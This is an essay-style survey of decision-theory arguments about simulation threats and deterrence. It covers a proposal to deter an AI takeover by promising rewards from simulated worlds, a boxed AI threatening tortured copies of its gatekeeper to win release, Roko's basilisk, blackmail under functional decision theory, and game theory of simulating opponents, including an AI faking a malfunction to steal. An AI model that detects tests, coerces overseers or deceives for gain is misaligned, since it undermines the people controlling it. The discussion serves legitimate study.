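Soares had criticized several versions of this idea before Matolcsi wrote. In one version, the AI hands over half the universe, and humans use part of that half to reward copies of the AI. If they return 1% of the universe, the AI ends up with 51%, when it could have kept everything. Matolcsi avoids this problem by having the reward come from worlds where humans win without the AI's help.

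Soares also argued that an AI could recognize the real world because the real world has far more computing power than any simulation humans could run. The AI might, for example, solve problems that need more computation than a simulator could provide. Matolcsi accepts this for simulations that people could build now, but expects that a civilization with the resources of many galaxies could deceive a young AI.

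Their main disagreement is about *p*. Soares distinguished uncertainty about humanity's chances from the proportion of possible futures in which it succeeds. Someone might be 20% confident of success because he sees a 20% chance that the problem is easy and nearly all futures go well, and an 80% chance that it is hard and almost none do. If it is hard, very few successful futures exist to provide resources on behalf of all the failed ones.

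Soares described this using the many branches into which some physicists think the universe splits. Suppose a doomed civilization could have succeeded only if 75 independent quantum events, each with even odds, had all turned out in its favor. Its *p* would be 1 in 2^75, or about 1 in 38 sextillion. To save one planet for each civilization that failed, the winners would have to give away about 38 sextillion planets. Soares thought they might be unable to buy even one star, whatever they offered.

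Matolcsi doubted that the odds could be so long, since wars, illnesses and even which children are born can depend on small accidents. He also argued that if all the accidents of the coming years could barely change the outcome, one researcher's work could barely change it either, and Soares would do better to work on malaria. Soares replied that people can reasonably work on a problem whose outcome is already determined if they don't know the outcome. When pressed, he said his best guess was still that saving a doomed Earth would take more than 75 lucky events, but that he hadn't considered the number in detail.

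The longer ago the branches separated, the easier it is to find one where civilization succeeded. But the people in that branch will have less in common with the civilizations that failed, and they will have more of those civilizations to rescue.

### Would the winners keep the promise?

Once humanity has won, it has nothing to gain by keeping the promise. The winners would be giving away planets to influence an AI that never took over their world. Schelling's threatener has the same problem after a threat fails, but may have a reputation to protect.

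Matolcsi wants to commit himself now because he expects to care less later. He is afraid that an AI will kill his friends, but after a million safe years he might prefer to keep the planets. One commenter replied that such a promise is just one person yelling at another, like a child telling his future self to spend all his money on comic books. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour a promise like that if it cost only a hundred-millionth of his wealth. Another commenter thought it would be safer to promise only to consider the plan carefully later.

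Nelson worried that people might keep a vague promise in a trivial, convenient way. Others may have better uses for the resources, but the plan doesn't need everyone to contribute if a few people with enough planets keep their word.

The AI also doesn't need to be certain that the winners will honor their offer. If it thinks there is an even chance they will, an offer of ten planets is worth five to it, which is still more than one. But it can't inspect the winners, so it has to judge them by what people said before the outcome was known. Matolcsi wrote his essay partly so that a future AI would find it and treat it as evidence.

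### Rival simulators

Another commenter told Matolcsi that "two can play this game". A victorious AI could also simulate its younger self and reward the copies that attacked humanity, which would start another brain race. That race favours whichever side is more likely to win. If humanity has a 1% chance of winning and would then run a million simulations, the AI needs to run only about 10,100 when it wins to match humanity's expected number, because 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 0.99 × 10,100.

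Whether this works depends on what the AI wants. If it cares about the total number of paperclips, giving its copies planets to turn into paperclips adds nothing, since it would have used the planets that way anyway. Matolcsi also points out that the reward takes up the most resources, and that humans who want to save the Earth may offer more than an AI that values every planet equally. But an AI that cares only about its own survival could promise eternal life to every copy of its younger self that attacks. Matolcsi says he doesn't know how to reason about that strategy.

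Simulators with no interest in humanity could also weaken the offer. Soares asked why an AI should expect a reward for being nice to people when the simulators might instead reward it for building giant gold obelisks. This resembles the objection to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods. But unlike gods who punish believers, simulators who like obelisks don't cancel the human offer unless the AI has to harm people to please them. They mainly reduce *q*. If only one in twenty of the AIs in this position is in a simulation that rewards mercy, ten planets are no longer enough, but twenty are.

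Matolcsi thinks humanity's descendants are the most obvious candidates because they would have a special reason to simulate the Earth at this point in its history.

### Would an AI reason this way?

An AI might never accept that it could be in a simulation. Nelson's example is AIXItl, a theoretical design that can't act sensibly if it knows of computers at least as powerful as itself. It therefore has trouble conceiving of many of the worlds in which someone might be simulating it. A programmer might also build in the assumption that the AI's world is real. Or the AI might treat the plan as coercion and ignore it as a matter of policy.

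Intelligence alone may not lead an AI to reason in the way the plan requires. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a decision theory can recommend the best choices by its own standard without helping the agents that follow it acquire more resources. So an AI could become powerful enough to take over the world without reasoning that way. An AI in a hurry might also kill a great many people during the takeover, before it had any reason to think about simulators.

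Researchers could at least test whether such beliefs affect current AI systems. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes giving AI systems a worldview in which they live in a simulation, and describes experiments to see whether this makes them less deceptive. A positive result would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that an AI would give up a planet because of an argument about copies of itself.

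According to Nelson, people never change their behaviour because of such arguments either, and he thought the reasons might apply to other powerful minds. He even guessed that Elga, in Dr. Evil's place, would honestly say that he wouldn't surrender, but admitted that nobody could prove this guess wrong.

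## Deciding in advance to refuse

Before anyone copies him, a selfish Dr. Evil wants to make himself unable to surrender, because he doesn't care what happens to a duplicate and knows he has the real battlestation. Once he has read the letter from the Philosophy Defense Force, he wants to surrender, because he may be the duplicate.

Suppose surrendering is as bad for him as a loss of 10, and torture is as bad as a loss of 100. The day before the copying, he expects to lose 10 by surrendering and nothing by refusing. He would accept a loss of up to 10 in exchange for a drug that made him incapable of surrendering, even though Dup would inherit its effects. After reading the letter, he thinks there is an even chance that he is Dup. He then expects to lose 50 by refusing and only 5 by surrendering, so he would accept a loss of up to 45 in exchange for an antidote.

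In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, Schelling discusses cases where people prefer one thing beforehand and another when the time comes, such as smoking, procrastinating and diving off a high board. Dr. Evil's case is a little different, because he wants the best result for himself at both times, but by the second he no longer knows which person he is.

The conflict also depends on whom he regards as himself beforehand. If he expects to wake up as either man with equal probability, he already expects to lose 50 by refusing and 5 by surrendering, so he doesn't want the drug unless it would stop the Force from making Dup.

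### A target not worth threatening

Yudkowsky relied on this kind of deterrence in a comment on Armstrong's boxed AI. He said he would never find himself in Dave's situation because he always presses the reset button in such situations. His point was that an AI that knew him well enough to simulate him would also know he would press the button, so it would have no reason to threaten him. He wasn't relying on pressing it before the AI could torture simulations of him, which, as another commenter, Wei Dai, had pointed out, the AI could have done already.

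The AI needs copies that respond as Dave does, because otherwise he has little reason to think he is one of them. But such copies also show the AI whether its threat will work. A less accurate copy might mislead the AI by giving in when Dave wouldn't, but a threat that relies on such a copy is also less likely to frighten him.

The reset button makes this deterrent much stronger. If Dave only said no, the AI would lose very little by making the threat. Suppose the AI would gain ten times as much by getting out as it would lose in a reset. It should then make the threat if it thinks the chance of success is more than 1/11. Dave therefore needs a fairly good reputation for pressing the button, and even that won't deter the AI if someone is going to wipe it tomorrow anyway.

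### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a case that makes the value of refusing easier to calculate. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target, and publishing it would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She predicts what the target would do, and starts the program only if she expects him to pay. The program then sends him a letter. Should he pay?

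Causal and evidential decision theorists both pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this, so she blackmails them. Before she made her prediction, both would have paid for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory. An agent who follows it asks what would happen if her way of deciding led to a different answer. The blackmailer's prediction depends on that way of deciding, so she reasons that if it led her to pay, she would get the letter and lose $1,000, and if it led her to refuse, no letter would come. She would therefore refuse even if the letter arrived, and a blackmailer who can predict this doesn't send it.

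No real predictor is perfect. Suppose the blackmailer is right with probability *a*, whether the target is someone who would pay or someone who would refuse. A payer gets a letter with probability *a*, so he expects to lose 1,000*a* dollars. A refuser gets one only if she makes a mistake, so he expects to lose 1,000,000(1 − *a*). Refusing is therefore the better policy if

*a* > 1000/1001,

or about 99.9%.

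| Accuracy | Expected loss of someone who pays | Expected loss of someone who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $900 | $100,000 |
| 99% | $990 | $10,000 |
| 99.9% | $999 | $1,000 |
| 99.99% | $999.90 | $100 |
| 100% | $1,000 | $0 |

Yudkowsky and Soares use a slightly different version, in which payers always get a letter and the blackmailer makes mistakes only about refusers. If she wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average, so their agent refuses. They say the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They presumably meant 0.11%, which would make the average cost $1,100.

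If the threatened harm is *H* and the demand is *D*, refusing is the better policy when *a*, the accuracy of the threatener's predictions, is more than *H*/(*H* + *D*). For a threat 100 times as bad as the demand, the required accuracy is just over 99%. Few people can predict a stranger that well, so refusing every demand could leave the target worse off against ordinary blackmailers. Someone who could run an exact copy of the target might be accurate enough.

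The blackmailer needs to be accurate too, because she also loses $1,000,000 whenever someone refuses. She profits only if more than 1,000 people pay for each one who refuses. If half of her potential targets are payers, her accuracy must be above 1000/1001, which is also the level at which refusing becomes the better policy.

The result changes if nearly everyone pays. Suppose 9,900 people out of 10,000 are payers and the blackmailer is right 95% of the time. She threatens 9,405 payers and 5 refusers, so she collects about $9.4 million and loses $5 million. Each refuser has a 5% chance of losing $1,000,000, an expected loss of $50,000, while each payer's expected loss is $950. But if half of the 10,000 were refusers, she would lose far more than she collected and should give up blackmail. Refusing can therefore protect a large group of people who reason alike, even when it would be a bad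 policy for one person among payers.

### When bad news works as a threat

Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about another letter, described in *Functional Decision Theory*. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to her only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay.

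An evidential decision theorist pays, because paying is evidence that she has no termites. The other two refuse. If the chance of termites is *p*, a refuser expects to lose 1,000,000*p*, while a payer expects to lose the same amount plus 1,000(1 − *p*), because she pays whenever her house is fine. A policy of paying only changes when the letter comes, since payers get it when they have no termites and refusers get it when they do.

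*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) contains a version in which a share-trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has read the program's source code sends it a message that exploits this estimate in a similar way. The expected loss from the scandal is $600,000 however the program responds to the message.

The table compares these cases with Dr. Evil's. *T* is again how bad torture is for him, and *C* is how bad surrendering is.

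| | Mechanical Blackmail | Termite letter | Dr. Evil, with one exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Pays | Refuses | Surrenders if *T* > *C* |
| Evidential | Pays | Pays | Surrenders if *T* > 2*C* |
| Updateless | Refuses if the predictor is accurate enough | Refuses | Refuses, if he ranks policies by what happens to the original |

The condition in the last cell matters because an updateless Dr. Evil who counts Dup's suffering as his own when choosing a policy would refuse only if refusing were likely enough to deter the Force.

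### The letter has already arrived

Many philosophers think it is absurd to refuse once the blackmail letter has arrived. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The target is certain that nothing like this will happen to him again, so refusing wouldn't deter future blackmail. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at picking people who will pay, but can make mistakes. Schwarz thinks the target would be insane not to pay, because he is already being blackmailed and can't change that, even though people who refuse are seldom blackmailed.

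Schwarz accepts that he can't prove this from premises both sides share, and that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime by following functional decision theory. But he would rather judge a theory by how well its followers do in each situation, however they got into it, and anyone who has already received the letter does better by paying. A comment on *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* dismisses this as an appeal to worlds with zero probability, and claims a trivial calculation shows that winning agents don't give in to blackmail. This is unfair to Schwarz, because his blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, so the probability isn't zero. The calculation also favours refusing only if those mistakes are rare enough.

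Another reply, from a defender of functional decision theory, is that the person reading the letter might be a hypothetical version of the target whom the blackmailer is considering, and that the reader's answer determines whether he is real or hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

That answer is harder to give if the blackmailer predicts by running a conscious copy. Suppose the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail runs one exact copy of Ann, shows it the letter, and starts the real program only if the copy pays. Suppose also that Ann is a causal decision theorist who cares about the real Ann's money even if she is the copy. If she is sure that she and her copy both refuse, she can infer that she is the copy, because the real Ann will never see a letter. Refusing then carries no risk and spares the real Ann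 a threat. But if she is sure that they both pay, there is an even chance that she is the real Ann, and refusing would be far too risky. So she has good reason to do whichever she already expects to do.

The target's trouble may be only that he had no way to bind himself. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defended standard decision theory this way in 2004, using a story about Eve and an apple. Satan offers her half of it, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on without end. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is as bad as losing 10. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up at −9. She could have avoided this by binding herself to stop after some number of pieces. The three philosophers concluded that her bad result doesn't count against the theory, because she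 suffers it only if she can't bind herself.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues that we should reject this defence because it would also excuse causal decision theorists for doing badly in Newcomb's problem, since they too would have done well if they could have bound themselves in time. Meacham also distinguishes having an option that settles what one will do later from having the willpower to carry out a plan. Willpower wouldn't help someone who always follows standard decision theory, because he can't carry out a plan that the theory will tell him to abandon. Dr. Evil therefore needs the drug rather than a firm resolution.

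Binding oneself also has a drawback that an updateless policy doesn't have. A causal decision theorist who turns himself into someone who refuses blackmail does so to influence future predictions. A comment on *Can you control the past?* points out that he will still ignore his connection to predictions made before he changed. A blackmailer who scanned his brain last year could therefore still get money from him.

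Some of this dispute is about what a decision theory is for. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* discusses the objection that a decision theory should say which decisions are sensible, and that which dispositions are good to have and how to program an AI are separate questions. It replies that this wins the argument by definition. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse between people with deeply held intuitions, and suggests treating the unusual theories as theories about commitment. On that reading, Schwarz can be right about what to do once the letter has arrived, while Yudkowsky and Soares can be right about what to commit to beforehand.

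Schwarz's alternative is to deter blackmailers by caring about revenge. A proud target would rather ruin himself and the blackmailer than submit, so even causal decision theory tells him to refuse. In Mechanical Blackmail, he would have to value revenge at more than $999,000. If the blackmailer misjudges him, he loses $1,000,000 like anyone else who refuses, but he gets some satisfaction from the revenge.

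### Copies altered to give in

One commenter replied to Yudkowsky that the AI could simulate large numbers of people who were very similar to him but didn't press the reset button. For example, the AI might copy Dave and edit out his stubbornness, so that the altered copies would give in to the threat.

The AI can't use these altered copies to predict what Dave will do, because it has removed the trait that determines whether he refuses. The copies also give him little reason to doubt that he is the original. If Dave always refuses and every altered copy gives in, he knows he is the original as soon as he refuses.

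The AI could get round this by making the copies slightly less obedient. If it runs a million of them and one in a thousand refuses, about 1,000 copies will refuse along with Dave. If he thinks he is equally likely to be any of the people who refuse, he should be about 99.9% confident that he is a copy. This might frighten a selfish causal decision theorist who can still change his mind. It shouldn't move someone who chose his policy in advance for the sake of the original, because the AI learns nothing from these copies about whether its threat will succeed.

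The AI can still use the altered copies as hostages if Dave cares about them. The commenter thought this could go badly, but also that an AI willing to do it had given Dave a very good reason to keep it in the box. A reputation for refusing helps Dave here too, unless the AI makes the copies anyway, by mistake or because it has already committed to ignoring refusals.

### Blackmail or trade?

Someone who refused every conditional offer would be safe from blackmail but couldn't trade with anyone. In the discussion of Armstrong's case, Yudkowsky thought it was obviously right to ignore blackmail and accept trades that benefit both sides. But he didn't know how to derive this policy, because it relied on parts of decision theory that nobody had worked out. Another commenter remembered a whiteboard note to the effect that the Singularity Institute, the research group Yudkowsky had co-founded,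 did not negotiate with counterfactual terrorists.

The same offer can be a threat or a trade. Suppose an AI is torturing a billion beings and offers to stop in exchange for something. One commenter argued that the target should refuse if the AI started the torture to put pressure on him, but accept if it simply enjoys torture, because it would then be giving up something it values.

This fits the strict sense of a threat as something the threatener would otherwise have no reason to carry out. But it also gives the AI a reason to acquire a taste for torture. Another commenter noted that the target might have to look back to a decision the AI made a billion years earlier to enjoy something because it would make better blackmail material. An AI that had made such a decision would now keep torturing even if nobody could offer it anything to stop, so its present motives would look genuine.

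Wei Dai suggested distinguishing threats from offers of trade by comparing each with what would happen if both sides went about their own business without trying to influence each other. Refusing a threat leaves the target worse off than this baseline, while refusing an offer of trade doesn't. Wei Dai found the baseline intuitively obvious but hadn't worked out whether anyone could define it rigorously.

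Another commenter saw no reason to treat that outcome as special. If someone who could make 1,000 paperclips offers to make 100 for a paperclip maximizer, the offer could equally be described as a threat to make 900 fewer than possible. Under Wei Dai's baseline, it is clearly an offer if the person would otherwise have made none, since even 100 is then an improvement. The baseline is harder to apply if the two have dealt with each other for years, because what each would now do on its own depends on their earlier bargains.

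Ann loses a good trade if she mistakes an honest offer for blackmail. If she makes the opposite mistake, she gives in to a threat and teaches others to present their threats as offers. A threatener may also misjudge her and start hurting hostages before discovering that she won't give in. Ignoring such a threatener or retaliating out of spite, as has been suggested, does little to help the hostages.

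### Why carry out the threat?

Once Dave has refused, torturing his copies uses up computing time and gets the AI nothing. It might want to show its next target that it carries out its threats, but nobody else can see what happens inside its computer, and if Dave presses the button, it may not have another target. If he releases the AI instead, the threat has succeeded and the AI has no use for torture either. It also no longer needs to keep any promise to treat obedient copies well.

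Exact copies give the AI even less reason to punish. If they all answer alike, either every copy has given in and there is nobody to punish, or every copy has refused and the original will too. In Wei Dai's version, the AI has already tortured or spared the copies before the original answers, but it still gains nothing from punishing them, because once it has seen the copies refuse, it knows that the threat won't work.

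Elga and Armstrong avoid this problem by assuming that the threatener is honest, and in Mechanical Blackmail the program does the damage automatically. Without an assumption like these, a target who believes that the AI reasons causally should expect it not to carry out the threat.

An updateless AI might punish the copies anyway, if enough targets can foresee that policy and give in because of it. If most targets refuse whatever the AI does, the policy only wastes its resources.

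The cost of making the threat also matters. In *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a near-perfect predictor demands $100 to keep an embarrassing secret. Making the threat costs him slightly more than nothing, which is enough to stop him from threatening anyone he expects to refuse. If threats were free and he didn't have to carry them out, he could threaten everybody and lose nothing when people refused.

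### Roko's basilisk

Roko's basilisk is an argument about a threatener that doesn't exist yet. In July 2010, a user called Roko posted it on LessWrong, the online forum where Armstrong had published his case earlier that year. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of the topic for several years, which helped make it famous.

Roko imagined a future superintelligence built to help humanity. It would prefer to have been built sooner, because people die every day that it doesn't exist and an earlier start might also prevent a catastrophe. It can't change the past, but if people today expected it to punish everyone who had known about it and failed to help, some might help out of fear. It would therefore seem to have a reason to be the kind of AI that punishes such people.

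In popular versions, the AI punishes simulated copies of people who have died. A selfish reader might worry that he is already one of the copies. This is Nelson's plan in reverse, with the AI influencing people by simulating them later.

Most people who have examined the argument think it fails. The simplest reason is that once the AI exists, punishing anyone can't make it exist sooner. This is convincing if the AI uses causal decision theory. But an updateless AI would still carry out a punishment if a policy of punishing had been worth adopting beforehand, so ruling that out takes a further argument.

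A further argument is that people today can't see what the AI's policy will be. In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer predicts the target, but here the target has to predict the threatener, a mind far more capable than his own that nobody has designed yet. Suppose 1% of the people who hear about the threat help build the AI out of fear. If 1% would have helped whether or not the AI was really going to punish anyone, it gains nothing by punishing the other 99%. It benefits only if people's fear depends on its actual policy. This argument assumes that nobody can work out the policy in advance, which seems safe for people reading about the AI on a forum, but less so for someone who has its design.

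A reader can also refuse to give in to threats. An AI with enough information to copy him should be able to predict that threatening him would be useless. This defence assumes that the AI's policy takes his refusal into account and that he really would have refused, so it offers little reassurance to someone who has already been frightened into sending money.

Another reply is that many different AIs are possible, and some of them might punish people for helping to build a rival. This reply resembles the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager and has the same weakness, which is that the threats would have to cancel out fairly closely. It is more persuasive to a reader who has no idea which AI people will build than to one who thinks one kind is much more likely than the rest.

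Others reply that they wouldn't care about a copy made after their death, or that nobody could reconstruct them accurately from surviving records. As with Dr. Evil and Dave, neither reply is much help to a reader who suspects he is already a copy.

Finally, an AI built to help humanity might not be willing to torture anyone. Roko's argument assumes that it would accept the suffering of a few people to save many more. Its builders would be best able to predict whether it would do this, and they could build one that wouldn't.

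## Simulating an opponent before playing against it

The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail predicts her target for free, so she always does it. Someone who predicts by running a copy has to pay for the computing, and may sometimes guess instead to save money. The person who was copied may then gamble that the copy won't be run.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) extends ordinary two-player games by letting one player simulate the other. Each player picks a move without seeing the other's, but the simulator can also give up *c* of its payoff to learn the other player's actual move and make the best reply. The simulated player either doesn't find out about the simulation or can't react to it. What happens inside the simulation doesn't affect anyone's payoff, so the simulator can get information from the copy but can't gain leverage by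 threatening to harm it.

### The trust game

Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers to manage it with an AI. If the AI cooperates, it will make a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble will split equally. But Bobble may have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. The table gives their payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

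| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice should trust Bobble only if the chance that it will defect is below 20%. But if she trusts Bobble, it earns more by defecting. In every equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player would gain by changing only their own, she walks out and both get nothing.

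Bobble therefore shares some of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in isolation and find out whether it will cooperate. If she always did this, Bobble would always cooperate. But then she would be wasting her $7,000 and would do better to trust Bobble without checking, in which case Bobble would defect. They can reach a stable deal only if both are somewhat unpredictable.

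Let *d* be the probability that Bobble defects. Trusting blindly is worth 25 − 125*d* to Alice, and simulating is worth 25(1 − *d*) − 7, because she walks out if she sees a defection. The two are equal when 100*d* = 7, so Bobble defects 7% of the time. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates. If she simulates with probability *s* and otherwise trusts blindly, Bobble gets 150(1 − *s*) by defecting, which equals 25 when *s* is 5/6.

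Alice then expects to gain $25,000 − $125,000 × 0.07 = $16,250, and Bobble expects $25,000. Both are better off than with no deal, although a little over 1% of the time Alice blindly trusts an AI that robs her.

Unfortunately, the old equilibrium still exists. If Alice expects Bobble to defect at least 72% of the time, a simulation isn't worth $7,000 to her, so she walks out without running one, and Bobble loses nothing by being dishonest.

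### Why a lower price doesn't mean more simulation

It would be natural to expect Alice to simulate more often as the price falls, but in this equilibrium she doesn't.

| Cost of simulating | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice's expected gain | Bobble's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 of the time | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 of the time | $16,250 | $25,000 |
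| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 of the time | $6,250 | $25,000 |

Alice has to simulate just often enough to leave Bobble indifferent between honesty and theft. How often that is depends on what Bobble gets from each, not on the price of simulation. If she simulated more often, Bobble would stop stealing, and she would be paying to confirm what she already knew. If Bobble could gain more by stealing, say $250,000, she would have to simulate nine times in ten.

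The price does affect Bobble's behaviour, because when simulation is cheap, even a small chance of defection makes it worthwhile for Alice to check. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that, as the cost changes, the simulator's strategy can stay the same while the simulated player's changes linearly, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium may change abruptly. In the trust game, the abrupt change happens at $20,000, above which Alice never simulates and there is no deal. Bobble therefore has a strong interest in getting the price below $20,000, but gains nothing if it falls further.

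### Handing over the first move

Having the option to simulate an opponent can hurt the simulator, even though he is free not to use it. Kovařík and colleagues show this with what they call the Commitment Game. In this version, Bob can simulate Ann, and his payoff is listed first.

| | Ann plays Left | Ann plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Bob plays Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Bob plays Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

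Without simulation, Ann plays Left, because it is better for her whatever Bob does. Bob therefore plays Down, so he gets 2 and she gets 1. She would prefer that she play Right and he play Up, but she can't get him to play Up by promising to play Right. He can't see her move, and if he did play Up, she would switch to Left and get 3.

Now suppose that Bob always simulates her, so he learns her move before choosing his own. If she plays Left, he plays Down and she gets 1. If she plays Right, he plays Up and she gets 2, so she plays Right. Her payoff rises from 1 to 2. His falls from 2 to 1, and the simulation reduces it further.

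The simulation has in effect given Ann the first move. Economists call a player in her position a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed in 1934 that a firm can gain by fixing its output before a rival does. If Bob always simulates Ann before a game of Chicken, she can safely drive on without throwing away her steering wheel, because he will learn that she plans to go straight and will swerve.

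Bob is certain to lose the first move only if someone pays him to simulate, because then he will always do it. If simulation is free, the original outcome of 2 and 1 is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If there is any chance that Ann will play Right by mistake, Bob does better to simulate, and once she expects him to, she will play Right on purpose. If simulation has a small cost, the original outcome is still an equilibrium, but there are others that are worse for Bob. For example, at a cost of 0.2 there is an equilibrium where he simulates half the time and otherwise plays Up, while she plays Left 10% of the time. His expected payoff is 0.9 and hers is 2.

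Bob does worse because Ann expects him to look. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, illustrate this with two firms. If both produce a moderate amount, each earns 6. If the first firm produces a lot and the second cuts back, the first earns 7 and the second 2. The first firm chooses without knowing whether the second can see its choice. If it thinks the chance that the second can see is at least 3/4, there is an equilibrium in which it produces a lot, and the second earns only 2 even if it can't see the choice. If the chance is at most 2/3, there is an equilibrium in which the first firm produces the moderate amount, and the second earns 6 even if it can see. Bob might therefore benefit from deleting his copy of Ann while she watches.

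Some economists have doubted that moving first is worth much if the other side has to pay to see the move. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, Felix Vardy showed in 2004 that any cost, however small, eliminates the leader's advantage in every equilibrium where nobody randomizes. If the second player is sure what the leader will do, she has no reason to pay to look, and if she isn't going to look, the leader can do something else. Morgan and Vardy (2013) found the same problem in many standard games, although the advantage returns if the players are not fully rational.

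Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer reply that people are almost never certain what someone else will do, so they will usually pay something to find out. The trust game avoids Vardy's problem in a similar way, because Bobble defects just often enough to make simulation worth paying for.

### Who gains from simulation

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can benefit both players when only a lack of trust prevents them from cooperating. Suppose both would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could commit to a move in advance. Then, except in some games with ties, allowing simulation creates a new equilibrium that is better for both than any they had before, as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. As in the trust game, the players may still fail to reach this equilibrium.

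In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. Suppose Ann picks a number from 1 to 10 and Bob tries to guess it. She pays him 1 if he is right, and he pays her 1 if he is wrong. Bob loses 0.8 per round on average without simulation, but wins 1 every round if he can simulate Ann for free.

Simulation can also hurt both players if cooperation depends on one of them keeping a secret. Suppose Bob invites Ann to join him in a business that would earn each of them 100. She would keep her profit in an account protected by a four-letter password. If Bob guessed the password, he could steal her money and end up with 200, leaving her with −10. If he guessed wrong, he would go to jail, which is worth −999 to him. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so he doesn't try, and the business goes ahead.

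But if Bob can easily run a copy of Ann, he can see which password it chooses. She expects him to do this, so she turns down the business and both lose the 100 they could have earned. Both would be better off if simulating her were too hard. Promising not to look doesn't help Bob, because once she has the money, he will want to break the promise.

In other games, the effect depends on what would have happened without simulation. With the earlier Chicken payoffs, if Bob always simulates Ann, he swerves and gets −1. Without simulation, he might have won and got 1, or each might have driven on 10% of the time, for an expected payoff of −0.1 each. So simulating Ann never helps Bob in this game, and it may hurt him.

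Suppose Ann and Bob want to spend the evening together but prefer different concerts. Going together is worth 2 to the person whose favourite they attend and 1 to the other, and going alone is worth nothing. If they choose separately and sometimes miss each other, they may expect only 2/3 each. If Bob always simulates Ann, she goes to her favourite concert and he follows her there. He gets 1, which is more than 2/3, even though she has the first move.

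Kovařík and colleagues also describe a game in which both players do best when simulation has a moderate cost. The game is unfair to the simulator if she never simulates and to the other player if she always does. Either can refuse to play, so both can profit only if simulation costs something, but not so much that she never uses it. In general, it is computationally hard to determine whether simulation will help both players, though the equilibria are easy to find when the cost is low and the payoffs contain no special coincidences.

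### A simulator who can't make threats

These results apply only to a simulator who always makes the best reply to the move he has seen. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point out that it rules out threats he would not want to carry out. The limitation is serious for simulation threats.

Suppose Bob demands 30 from Ann and says that if she refuses, he will spend 10 to make her lose 40. He simulates her and sees that she will refuse. Punishing her would cost him 10 and gain him nothing, so his best reply is to do nothing. She refuses because she knows this. Bob can predict her refusal by simulating her, but that doesn't make his threat credible.

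The result would be different if Bob could first bind himself to a reply to each of Ann's possible moves. If he were bound to punish a refusal, Ann would lose 30 by paying and 40 by refusing, so she would pay. In the Commitment Game, he could bind himself to play Down whatever the simulation showed. Ann would then get 1 from Left and 0 from Right, so she would play Left, and Bob would again get 2. The simulated player therefore loses her advantage if she knows that the simulator has already committed to a policy.

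Mechanical Blackmail does fit the model, because the blackmailer doesn't have to carry out the punishment herself. Her only choice is whether to start the program, and her best reply is to start it only against a target whose policy is to pay. If she always simulates him perfectly, he has the first move, so he chooses to refuse and she leaves him alone.

If she couldn't simulate him, refusing would never leave him better off than paying, and it might cost him $1,000,000. If she always simulates him and he can fix his policy before she does, he should refuse even according to ordinary game theory.

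### When the simulated player can toss a coin

In the 2023 model, a simulation reveals the player's actual move even if she chooses at random. This assumption is reasonable if the simulator can copy the process that produces the randomness. But Ann could choose her move by flipping a real coin, and Bob couldn't learn how it would land by simulating her.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, study a simulator who learns only the probabilities of an opponent's moves. Suppose a robot plays rock-paper-scissors by choosing each move at random with equal probability. The original kind of simulation would reveal the robot's actual move, so the simulator could beat it. The new kind reveals only the probabilities, which don't help. If the robot's owner instead chooses at random between a robot that always plays rock,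 one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, both kinds of simulation reveal what the chosen robot will play.

This change eliminates cooperation in the simplest trust game. Suppose that if Alice trusts the robot and it cooperates, she and the robot's owner each gain 20. If it defects, she loses 100 and the owner gains 100. Simulating the robot costs her 2.

If the robot cooperates 99% of the time, Alice will still trust it after simulating it, since she expects to gain 18.8. The owner can therefore lower the robot's cooperation rate to 5/6, where she expects to gain nothing by trusting it. By assumption, she settles ties in the owner's favour, so after simulating the robot she would still trust it, and the owner would expect 33.3 instead of 20. But Alice can foresee that she wouldn't recover the 2 she would spend on simulation, so she walks out without simulating.

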